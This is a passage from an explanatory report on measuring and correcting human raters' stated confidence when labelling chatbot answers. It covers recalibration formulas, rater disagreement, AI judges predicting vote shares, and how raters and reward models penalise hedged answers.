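A project can learn how much each rater's confidence is worth and weight it accordingly. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the true answers and each person's error rates from the answers alone. Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores*, extended it to people who also report high or low confidence. Applied to raters who flag faulty chatbot answers, it would work like this:

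1. Start with the share of raters who flagged each answer as an estimate of the probability that it is faulty.
2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate how often each rater flags faulty answers and how often they flag sound ones. Then estimate how often the rater is confident in each of four situations: flagging a faulty answer, flagging a sound one, passing a faulty one and passing a sound one.
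3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is faulty, by multiplying the odds as in the invented-citation example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two raters, C and D, each flag 80% of faulty answers and 20% of sound ones, so a flag from either multiplies the odds of a fault by 4. C is usually confident when right and hesitant when wrong, while D is nearly always confident.

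| | Confident when flagging a faulty answer | Confident when flagging a sound answer | Probability of a fault after a confident flag | Probability of a fault after a hesitant flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater C | 75% | 25% | 92% | 57% |
| Rater D | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The figures in the last two columns apply when half of all answers are faulty. C's confidence multiplies the odds by a further 3 (75% / 25%), for a total of 12, and C's hesitation divides them by 3. D's confidence doesn't change the odds, because D is just as confident when wrong. If a rater were more confident when wrong than when right, the method would count confidence as evidence against that rater's judgement.

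Oyama and colleagues tested this on 100 workers, who each chose between two species names for ten photographs of birds. Workers' average confidence was only loosely related to their accuracy (correlation 0.455), and many were clearly over- or underconfident. With five workers per photograph, the new method was much more accurate than a majority vote or the original Dawid-Skene method. With 50 workers, all the methods did about equally well. But ten photographs is a very small test.

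In a second experiment, 42 people answered 120 general-knowledge questions. With about five answers per question, a simpler version that assumed everyone had the same confidence habits did best. People's average confidence varied less in this experiment, so there was less to gain from estimating each person's habits separately, and each extra estimate adds room for error.

The method is attractive because it needs no known-answer items, but it relies on agreement among raters instead. Baba (2018), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, warns that most methods of this kind fail when the majority is wrong, because they treat people who agree with the majority as reliable. If most raters prefer the longer answer, a rater who isn't swayed by length will look unreliable. A project can reduce this risk by including some known-answer items and fixing their true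 answers in step 2.

### Stretching and shrinking the odds

The other common correction needs known-answer items from the start, but only two numbers per rater. In a form used by *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), it is

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = γ ln(p / (1 − p)) + τ

where p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, γ is the slope and τ is the intercept. Statisticians call this linear-in-log-odds recalibration. A slope below 1 moves probabilities towards 50% and corrects overconfidence. A slope above 1 moves them towards 0% and 100% and corrects underconfidence.

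Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time when saying 90%, and has no bias towards either answer, so that the intercept is zero. The slope is

γ = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 0.847 / 2.197 = 0.386

When the same rater says 80%, the log odds are ln 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by 0.386 gives 0.535, which is a probability of 63%. A stated 95% becomes 76%. With results at more than one confidence level, a project would use ordinary logistic regression to find the slope and intercept that make the rater's actual results most likely.

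The intercept corrects a bias in one direction, which could be a habit of favouring whichever answer appears first in comparisons, or a wrong base rate in fault-finding. For example, a rater might judge answers as though half of them had an invented citation, when only 5% do. If that rater says 80%, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −ln 19 turn it into the correct 17%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used the same kind of model to measure people's judgments of possibly cancerous blood cells. Before any training, the three groups had average intercepts between 0.07 and 0.13, so when they said 50%, the cell was cancerous about 52% or 53% of the time, a bias hardly worth correcting.

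Slopes are hard to estimate from a few items. If the 70% in the example comes from 100 answers, the rater's true success rate is probably between 61% and 79%, and a stated 80% should be corrected to somewhere between 57% and 70%. With only 20 answers, the success rate could be anything from 50% to 90%, so the rater might be guessing or might be perfectly calibrated.

One remedy is a hierarchical model, which pulls each person's slope and intercept towards the group's average, especially when there is little data on that person. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014) corrected individual forecasts this way before combining them. This improved the average Brier score by 28.2% over simply averaging the forecasts.

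The formula can't correct claims of certainty, because the log odds of 100% are infinite and any positive slope leaves them infinite. A project could treat 100% as 99%, which the slope of 0.386 turns into 85%, or as 99.9%, which becomes 93%, but the choice is arbitrary. This could be a serious problem. Oyama and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the probabilities test-takers gave for their answers were 0% or 100%, and that people needed training to express their confidence properly. A simpler fix is to treat "100%" as a separate category and replace it with the rater's success rate on those items, which was 80% for the invented trainee Baruch.

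With a zero intercept, the correction also never moves a probability across 50%, so it can't change which answer a rater chose. If the average rater is 60% sure that the Panama Canal is longer than the Suez Canal, the correction can raise or lower that 60% but can't bring it below 50%. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that when most people are wrong, making their average forecast more extreme pushes it further from the truth.

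Correcting overconfidence that all raters share equally may gain developers little. If each pair has one soft label and all raters share a slope of 0.386, the correction multiplies every reward gap by 0.386. Developers could get the same ideal chatbot by leaving the labels uncorrected and making the penalty for drifting from its starting point about 2.6 times as strong (1/0.386), because only the ratio of gap to penalty matters. They usually tune this penalty anyway. Correction is more valuable when some raters are much more overconfident than others, or when the project averages several raters' probabilities for each pair.

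### Correcting for unreliable raters in preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene approach to comparisons of chatbot answers. They used two datasets, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 people) and HelpSteer2. They estimated how likely each rater was to choose A, B or a tie when the "true" preference was A, when it was B and when it was a tie. They dropped comparisons that came out as ties and gave more weight to those on which reliable raters agreed. Then they trained chatbots on the remaining pairs with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model.

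MultiPref's raters had also reported how confident they were, which allowed a direct comparison. Huang and colleagues trained one more chatbot after simply removing the comparisons with the least confident raters. The results are the shares of prompts on which each chatbot, based on a small Llama 3 model, beat an older version of GPT-4:

| Training data for DPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
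|---|---|---|
| Plain combination of votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident comparisons removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Corrected for rater reliability | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Removing low-confidence comparisons helped a little on these two measures, though it slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score that isn't adjusted for length. Correcting for reliability helped more, but with Qwen2.5 as the base model, it lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

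This is the closest evidence so far on raters who judge chatbots, but it does not test corrected probabilities. The researchers used stated confidence only to discard comparisons, and did not recalibrate it or turn it into soft labels. Their own method also discards many comparisons as ties, 29% in MultiPref against 12% with a plain combination of votes, so some of the improvement may come from removing doubtful pairs.

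The reliability estimates have weaknesses too. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all the grades in the same position in the data as one person's.

### Correction compared with training

Training and recalibration both need items with known answers. Training uses them to show raters their track record, and recalibration uses them to estimate the slope for correcting raters' probabilities. The same items work for both, so a project that can train its raters can usually recalibrate their probabilities as well.

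Stone and Opel's art history experiment allows a rough comparison. The untrained students had been right on 58% of the harder slides in the first test. Suppose somebody had thrown away their stated probabilities in the second test and written 58% next to every answer they chose. They were right on 60% of those slides, so their Brier score would have been

0.60 × (1 − 0.58)² + 0.40 × 0.58² = 0.240

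| Second test, harder slides | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.273 |
| Calibration record | 0.259 |
| No training, every probability replaced with 58% | 0.240 |
| Art history lecture | 0.233 |

So a very crude correction would have worked better than calibration training, and only the lecture would have done better. This comparison slightly favors the correction, because it assumes that somebody knows which slides are hard.

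Recalibration can also correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. The 70 intelligence analysts who took a commercial course were underconfident on true/false questions, and the course made them more underconfident. Recalibrating with a separate slope for each kind of question could have raised their confidence on true/false questions and widened their ranges.

But recalibration can't improve resolution, which is a rater's ability to distinguish strong cases from weak ones. Knowledge of the subject can help with that, and training in base rates may too. Training can also lead people to seek help when they are unsure, as it did in Sieck and Arkes's experiment, whereas a correction comes too late to affect whether they do.

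The biggest risk is applying a correction to a different kind of case from the ones used to estimate it. If the rater with a slope of 0.386 moves to easier pairs, where they are right 85% of the time when they say 80%, the old correction turns that 80% into 63%, which is 22 points too low. Without the correction, the label would be only 5 points too low. Moving to easier pairs is likely to cause this kind of error because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines how the slope for prediction market prices depends on the subject, but markets are very different from raters. A safer approach is to estimate separate slopes for, say, medical and coding questions, though each slope needs its own known-answer items.

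Training has the same weakness, but a bad correction is much easier to undo. If the project has kept the original probabilities, it can estimate a new slope from fresh known-answer items and apply it to labels collected months ago. The project has no way to find out what a trained rater would have said without the training.

A project that both trains raters and corrects their probabilities has to re-estimate the slope after the training. Suppose the rater from the example learns to say 70% instead of 90% and is now perfectly calibrated. The old slope would turn that 70% into 58%, correcting for overconfidence that the training had already removed.

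## Cases where no fact settles the label

Calibration training and recalibration both need items with known answers, which don't exist for questions such as which of two poems is better. A rater can still say "70% sure that A is better", but a project can check or train that estimate only after deciding what it should predict. The most useful target is usually the share of people who would choose A, because the project can check it by collecting votes. Scoring raters against the majority's choice instead will teach them to overstate their confidence. If a project hired raters to represent the public's views, it probably shouldn't score their opinions at all.

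### Four meanings of "70% sure"

Suppose a rater is comparing the two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". The rater finds recipe A tiresome and would choose it only one day in ten. The project lead, who settles disputed cases, loves nonsense verse and picks poems like A nine times out of ten. Of 100 raters, 70 would choose A.

| What the number means | Right number for A | What would confirm it |
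|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lead would choose A | 90% | The lead's verdicts on many such pairs |
| Share of raters who would choose A | 70% | A panel's votes |
| Chance that this rater would choose A next week | 10% | The same rater's repeated choices |
| How strongly the rater prefers A | No probability | Nothing |

The lead's verdict is the easiest target to train raters to predict. Each verdict is either A or B, so a rater can keep the same calibration record as for factual questions about canals, though this teaches the rater the lead's taste.

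Estimates of vote shares need more careful scoring. A project can score a rater's estimate against one randomly chosen voter, and stating the true share still gives the best Brier score on average. But when voters split 70 to 30 on a pair, even a perfect estimate averages 0.21. A trainee who sees that score might think they are bad at the task, so the project should compare it with the best possible average score for those pairs.

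Labellers can also easily confuse the share of people who would choose a label with the probability that the label is correct. Collins and colleagues asked people for the most probable label of a blurry photograph, but encouraged them to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond. If a photograph shows a frog that most people would take for a cat, someone who recognises the frog could report either the high probability that it is a frog or the low share of people who would say so. Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, found that asking for finer-grained annotations about a crowd's answers sometimes made the results worse.

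A project can check a rater's prediction of their own future choice by showing the pair again. If someone chooses A with probability r each time, independently, they make the same choice twice with probability r² + (1 − r)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 59% of repeated choices were the same after "slightly better" and 74% after "much better". If all pairs with the same grade were equally uncertain, these rates would correspond to probabilities of about 71% and 85%. These figures are very rough because there were only 29 slight preferences and some of the changes may have been to "about the same". Feedback on this kind of prediction could also encourage raters to adopt a crude rule, such as always choosing the shorter poem, because that is the simplest way to become predictable.

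Strength of preference is not a probability, so no outcome can show that a rater overstated it. Choices don't reveal it either, as the example of the tidier layout showed. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) therefore asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments and trained models so that the gap between two answers' rewards matched the amount. The labellers said naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer.

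Models trained on the amounts of money people named predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because only those models had learned from amounts. They also did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is stronger evidence that the amounts are useful. A course in probability would do little to improve this kind of label, because the main problem is that some people name larger sums than others. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation.

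### What the rater is there to do

The meaning a project should choose depends on why it uses human raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and exercising authority.

Some raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to label. InstructGPT's researchers described their work this way ("we are aligning to our preferences"), and they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers in this position can overrule any label, and training raters to predict their verdicts does no harm. Coyne thinks hard labels are usually sufficient here, because disagreement between raters is only noise around the designers' view. Probabilities would still be useful, since a rater who says 55% has found a case the designers may want to decide themselves.

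Raters who give evidence may be reporting on a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, in which case everything in the earlier sections applies. They may also be giving evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether a song lyric is offensive. Coyne describes two ways to find out what a community thinks. A project can hire people who are good at sensing what others think, or it can poll a representative sample. Probability training should help the people hired for this skill, but it could ruin the poll.

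Suppose 70 of 100 representative raters prefer A and 30 prefer B. If they all report their own taste, the label is 70% and the reward gap settles at 0.85. If the project instead trains them to predict perfectly what most people would choose, all 100 click A, the reward gap grows without limit, and the data no longer show that 30 of them prefer B. If the same trained raters state the share instead, they all write 70%, which preserves the split, although one such rater would have been enough. It is therefore risky to train raters to predict other people while storing only their clicks.

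In the third and most unusual role, Coyne imagines raters as a "mini-legislature", whose decisions count because of who the raters are, not because the decisions are correct. The raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developers must accept their decisions. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. The vote share would still be a fact about people, but knowing that 70% of raters favoured one option would not settle whether the developers should adopt it.

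Feedback is hard to justify for such raters. Coyne argues that their authority comes from their independence, which designers suppress by selecting people who agree with them, calibrating raters with worked examples and overriding those who deviate. Probability training could suppress it too. A rater in the minority who is told "incorrect" after every honest answer will probably start to answer differently or leave. In Sieck and Arkes's experiment, training made people defer more to a statistical formula, which helped because they were guessing other people's opinions. Deferring would have made their answers worse if they had been asked for their own opinions.

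A project could avoid this by teaching raters only what the numbers mean and giving no feedback on their opinions. But that kind of training has the least evidence behind it, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's long written instructions on calibration made no significant difference. Raters could practise on factual questions instead, but the skill may not transfer to questions of taste.

The objection matters less for most commercial labelling than it may seem. Contractors chosen because they agree with the designers are not a representative sample, so training them cannot take away the authority that such a sample would have. The objection matters a great deal if a company says it is consulting the public.

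### Disagreement and inconsistency

Training away disagreement is a concern only if the disagreement is worth keeping. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that much of it is. For example, when someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", labellers could plausibly read the reply as a yes or a no. Plank calls plausible differences like this "human label variation" and separates them from errors such as slips of attention. Plank cites an earlier study of whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Majority votes hide this variation, and deleting cases with low agreement wastes data and can make models worse.

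Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) say in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* that for ambiguous data "the annotation distribution itself is the ground truth".

If disagreement comes from people's values, it should shrink when we compare people with similar values. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) tests this with a score that is 0 if grouping raters by their inferred values leaves disagreement unchanged and 1 if it eliminates disagreement. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the score rose as the grouping used more social and cultural details. This is suggestive, but smaller groups tend to disagree less even if they are formed at random.

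Plank says that telling errors from real variation is an open challenge, and the errors may be common. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express any preference. They searched two datasets with scores from 0 to 100, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

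Those medians somewhat overstate the problem. Only 20% of all PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so the people who rated many similar items must have been much more consistent than the median rater. In PluriHarms, more than half of the comparisons involved prompts that differed in meaning, so some of the gaps in scores were justified. Where the prompts were equivalent, 29% of the scores still differed by more than 15 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to an equivalent request with different wording.

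Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same answer:

- They put 25 down to "non-attitudes", where the rater had no preference to report. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- In 14 cases, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
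- Four looked like mistakes, and one like a real preference that had not yet settled.

These types should be treated differently. If somebody would choose A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that 75% can be a sensible label. For the greeting, a probability would not describe anything. Training might at least teach raters that 50% is an acceptable answer, or that they should use an option such as "about the same" if the form has one.

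Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. People who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference, so the consistent raters were not necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

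A project can distinguish disagreement between labellers from wavering within each labeller by showing them some pairs twice. If 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, they will all make the same choice the second time. If all 100 waver and each chooses A 70% of the time, the first vote produces the same soft label of 70%, but only about 58% of them will repeat their choice. Only the first group contains a minority whose view training could suppress.

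### The majority is a poor answer key

The obvious way to give raters feedback on matters of taste is to collect votes, call the majority's choice correct, and mark the raters against it. This would be a mistake if the project wants them to predict shares. Suppose a rater sees 50 pairs on which a large panel splits 70 to 30 and correctly says 70% every time. The majority's choice is "right" on all 50, so the calibration record shows a success rate of 100% and severe underconfidence. The Brier score also rewards the wrong answer:

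| The rater says | Score against the majority's choice | Average score against one random voter |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so a rater learns to say 100% from feedback based on the majority and 70% from feedback based on random voters.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, demonstrate the same problem in AI models. They made an artificial dataset with two clear groups of points and an ambiguous group whose labels were split 70 to 30 between two classes. They trained a small network on majority labels, then recalibrated it with temperature scaling, which multiplies a model's log odds by 1/T. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.3 to 9.6 points when measured against labels drawn from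 the real 70/30 split. The best T for the majority labels was 0.62, which would turn a correct 70% into 80% in a choice between two options.

More flexible corrections didn't solve the problem, because they were aiming at the same wrong target. Changing the target worked much better. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points against people's actual votes, for one model that recognises CIFAR-10 photographs and another that judges whether one sentence follows from another:

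| Labels used to fit the temperature | Photographs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| One random vote per case | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| All the votes, about 51 or 100 per case | 1.5 | 3.2 |

One random vote per case worked as well as the whole panel, so a project may not need panels to recalibrate its raters' predicted shares if it has enough pairs of predictions and votes. Tao and colleagues used more than 1,500 cases for each correction, but a rater may have only a few hundred.

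Developers can lose information about disagreement when they average graded ratings before training a model. Four ratings of 3 out of 5 have the same average as two 1s and two 5s, but only the second set shows that raters disagreed. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compares models trained on the full spread of ratings with models trained on the average or a yes/no version. Across several subjective tasks, the first group matched the spread of human judgments better and needed much less recalibration, and their predictions were about as accurate or more accurate. A project that collects several ratings per answer can use this method without training its raters.

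### AI raters trained to predict shares

Many projects now use AI models as raters. *Judging with Confidence* defines the correct probability for such a rater as the chance that a person drawn at random from a chosen population would prefer answer B to answer A. The researchers trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state that chance.

One method was ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, with the vote share as the answer to imitate. The other was reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The model stated a probability p that B was better, and then received a reward based on a single vote y, which was 1 for B and 0 for A:

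Brier reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Logarithmic reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Both rewards are highest on average when p is the true share, even though the model never sees that share. The logarithmic reward penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the model predicts 99% and the vote goes the other way, it loses 0.98 under the Brier reward and 4.6 under the logarithmic one, compared with a perfect prediction. The researchers capped the logarithmic penalty at 6.9 because it would otherwise be infinite for a wrong prediction of 100%.

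These are the results for Gemma on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Method | Typical error in the share | Calibration error | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, stated probability | 35 points | 11.8 points | 78% |
| No training, temperature scaling | 29 points | 8.3 points | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on shares | 31 points | 9.7 points | 83% |
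| Logarithmic reward | 31 points | 11.4 points | 85% |
| Brier reward | 28 points | 8.8 points | 87% |

The Brier reward gave the best predictions, possibly because the heavy penalties in the logarithmic reward made training less stable. Training Qwen with the Brier reward reduced its typical error from 43 points to 30. It also made Qwen much less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, Qwen gave the same verdict 50% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards.

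Temperature scaling calibrated Gemma slightly better than the Brier reward did, but Qwen clearly worse. Training with the Brier reward also changed which answers the models preferred, which temperature scaling can't do. In this respect the models did better than most people in the calibration studies, who learned to be less confident but barely improved their choices.

The trained models were still unreliable, with typical errors of about 30 points. The researchers conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on one vote each for many pairs than on ten votes each for fewer. That may be right, but the two groups of models also learned by different methods, so the comparison can't show how much the number of pairs mattered.

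A bigger limitation is that the votes came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona for each vote. Nobody knows how closely this simulated population resembles real people. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each judged. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, which is now an old model. Their F1 scores, which account for how well a judge handles each type of verdict, were nearly equal at 62.2 and 61.8. This test used only the majority's choice, so it didn't measure how well the models predicted human vote shares.

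Human raters could get the same instructions and the same scores, but they may not learn as much from them. In Sieck and Arkes's experiment, feedback on 120 guesses about other people's opinions did not reduce overconfidence, while these models learned from 50,000 votes. A single vote is very weak feedback for someone who will see only a few hundred practice pairs. If the true share is 70%, the standard deviation is 46 points for one vote and 14 points for the split of a ten-person panel. So for training people, as opposed to models, it is probably worth paying for panels and showing the rater how each one split.

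## How raters judge answers that express doubt

A chatbot's answer can express doubt, as in "probably the Suez Canal, but I'm not certain". Raters seem to like such answers slightly less than answers that express no doubt, and reward models often score them far lower. A rater who can put a probability on the claim can choose between answers in a principled way, by preferring the one whose stated confidence is closer to that probability. Nobody seems to have tested whether teaching raters this rule improves their labels.

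### From a slight dislike to an overconfident model

Suppose two answers make the same claim, one flatly and one with a hedge, and raters choose the flat one 55% of the time. The reward gap settles at ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The effect on the ideal chatbot depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. Its odds of writing the flat answer rather than the hedged one rise by 22% if β is 1 and more than sevenfold if β is 0.1.

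The reward model can also exaggerate raters' preference for confident answers. Hedging words are easier to detect than errors, which take knowledge to identify. If these words are more common in rejected answers for any reason, the model may learn to give lower scores to answers that contain them.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of doubt and certainty in four collections of comparisons used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters preferred plain texts, which had neither, and chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. But the researchers didn't check whether the hedged texts were correct, so some may have been rejected because they were worse answers.

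The reward model penalised hedging much more heavily than the raters did. For replies to questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means a 99.7% preference for plain wording. The raters' choices would justify a gap of about 0.2 at most. This comparison is rough because the raters and the reward model judged different texts, but the raters' slight dislike of hedging does seem to have become a near-certain preference against it. Similarly, among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, only the one trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

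### Confident wording hides errors

Raters may also believe confident answers too easily, which is worse than disliking hedges. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Raters hired online marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

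| Wording | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most, even though their instructions asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Some of the shortfall arises because the researchers used the most common of four raters' verdicts, so an error that only one rater noticed wasn't counted. The researchers' figures come from only about 50 or 60 outputs of each kind, so the true error rates of cautious and assertive outputs may be closer than they look. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

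A later analysis, *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), suggests that users favour confident answers about as strongly as accurate ones. The researchers took 10,000 conversations from mid-2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. An AI model tagged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers measured how well the tags matched the votes, on a scale from −1 to 1. More confident statements scored 0.10, factual correctness 0.11, and admitting limits or uncertainty −0.05. A score of 0.10 means users chose the more confident answer at least 55% of the time when the two differed. These are correlations, so they don't show that confidence itself won votes, and chatbots may sound more confident when their answers are correct.

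### Newer models, and causes other than raters

Newer reward models still show this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared these with unhedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school mathematics questions, the top-ranked model preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one 99% of the time. One model was an exception on a set of general-knowledge questions, where it preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time.

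Fein and colleagues largely removed reward models' penalty for hedging correct answers without new labels from raters. They found the direction in each model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from unhedged ones, and subtracted it. The penalty fell to within four points of zero in all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train chatbots with the corrected models, but the method is an inexpensive alternative to retraining raters.

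Feedback training may not always make chatbots overconfident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), reward models preferred an answer when it came with a high confidence score rather than a low one. Yet when the researchers gave a Llama 3 model ordinary feedback training and had it answer directly, its calibration error fell on four of six tests. The error rose on five of the six when some of the training prompts also asked for a confidence score. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that models' numerical confidence became better calibrated after RLHF, while their internal probabilities became less well calibrated.

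Models can become overconfident without human raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame training and benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting doubt. Some newer methods reward a model for answers that a program can check, and their effect on the model's confidence depends on how the reward is calculated. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small Qwen models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models.

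*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a calibration reward reduced models' calibration error but did not make their confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The studies of people found a similar limit. Before training, fewer than 5% of the models' stated confidences were below 50%, so they rarely produced a low number that the reward could reinforce.

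Today's best models still guess a lot. Artificial Analysis (2025), a testing company, runs a factual test that gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for declining to answer. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. That implies about 12% wrong and 9% declined, so when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. These figures don't show how much of this guessing comes from raters.

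### The 85% crossover

Suppose answer A is a flat "X" and answer B is "probably X, about 70%". Let p be the rater's own probability that X is true, and read the flat answer as a claim of 100%. A's Brier score is 0 if X is true and 1 if it is false, while B's is 0.09 or 0.49. The expected scores are

A: 1 − p

B: 0.09p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.49 − 0.4p

Lower is better, so the hedged answer wins when

0.49 − 0.4p < 1 − p

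0.6p < 0.51

p < 0.85

| Rater's probability for X | Flat "X" | "Probably X, about 70%" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.09 |

An answer's expected Brier score grows with the squared distance between its stated probability and the rater's own, so the closer answer has the lower, better score. A flat answer counts as 100%, so an answer that states a probability s is better whenever the rater's probability p is below (1 + s)/2. For an answer that states 70%, the threshold is 85%, which a rater can find without algebra because it is halfway between 70% and 100%. The rater who leaned two to one (about 67%) towards the Suez Canal should therefore prefer "probably the Suez Canal, about 70%" to a flat "the Suez Canal".

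Reading a flat answer as 100% is similar to what users do, though it may seem harsh. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on flat openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain". They relied on hedged openings only about 10% of the time. If a project reads flat answers as 95% instead, the crossover falls to 82.5%.

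### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule can pick the wrong answer when the two answers make different claims. Suppose the same rater compares a flat "the Suez Canal" with "probably the Panama Canal, about 60%". The expected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, and lower is better, so the rule favours the Panama Canal even though the rater thinks it is probably wrong. A user who only wants the best guess would be right two times in three with the Suez answer and one time in three with the Panama answer. Raters should therefore judge the claims first, and use the rule only between answers that make the same claim.

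The rule also works only if the rater's probability is sound. If the evidence supports 75% and an overconfident rater believes 95%, the rule selects the flat answer when the hedged one is better. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive wording seems to have made raters more likely to believe the claim. A flat answer could therefore be selected because its tone raised the rater's probability above 85%.

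A project could avoid this by showing raters only the bare claim, recording the probability they give it, and using that to work out the preferred answer. Raters would then need to be good at stating probabilities but wouldn't need to learn the rule. One of Leng and colleagues' methods does something similar with a reward model. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and then raises or lowers the reward according to whether the confidence fits that score.

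Most hedges don't state a probability. If "probably" means 60%, the crossover is 80%, and if it means 90%, the crossover is 95%. "I'm not entirely sure" could mean almost anything, and a disclaimer at the end of a long answer may not apply to any particular claim. The project could assign numbers to common phrases, but users might interpret those phrases differently.

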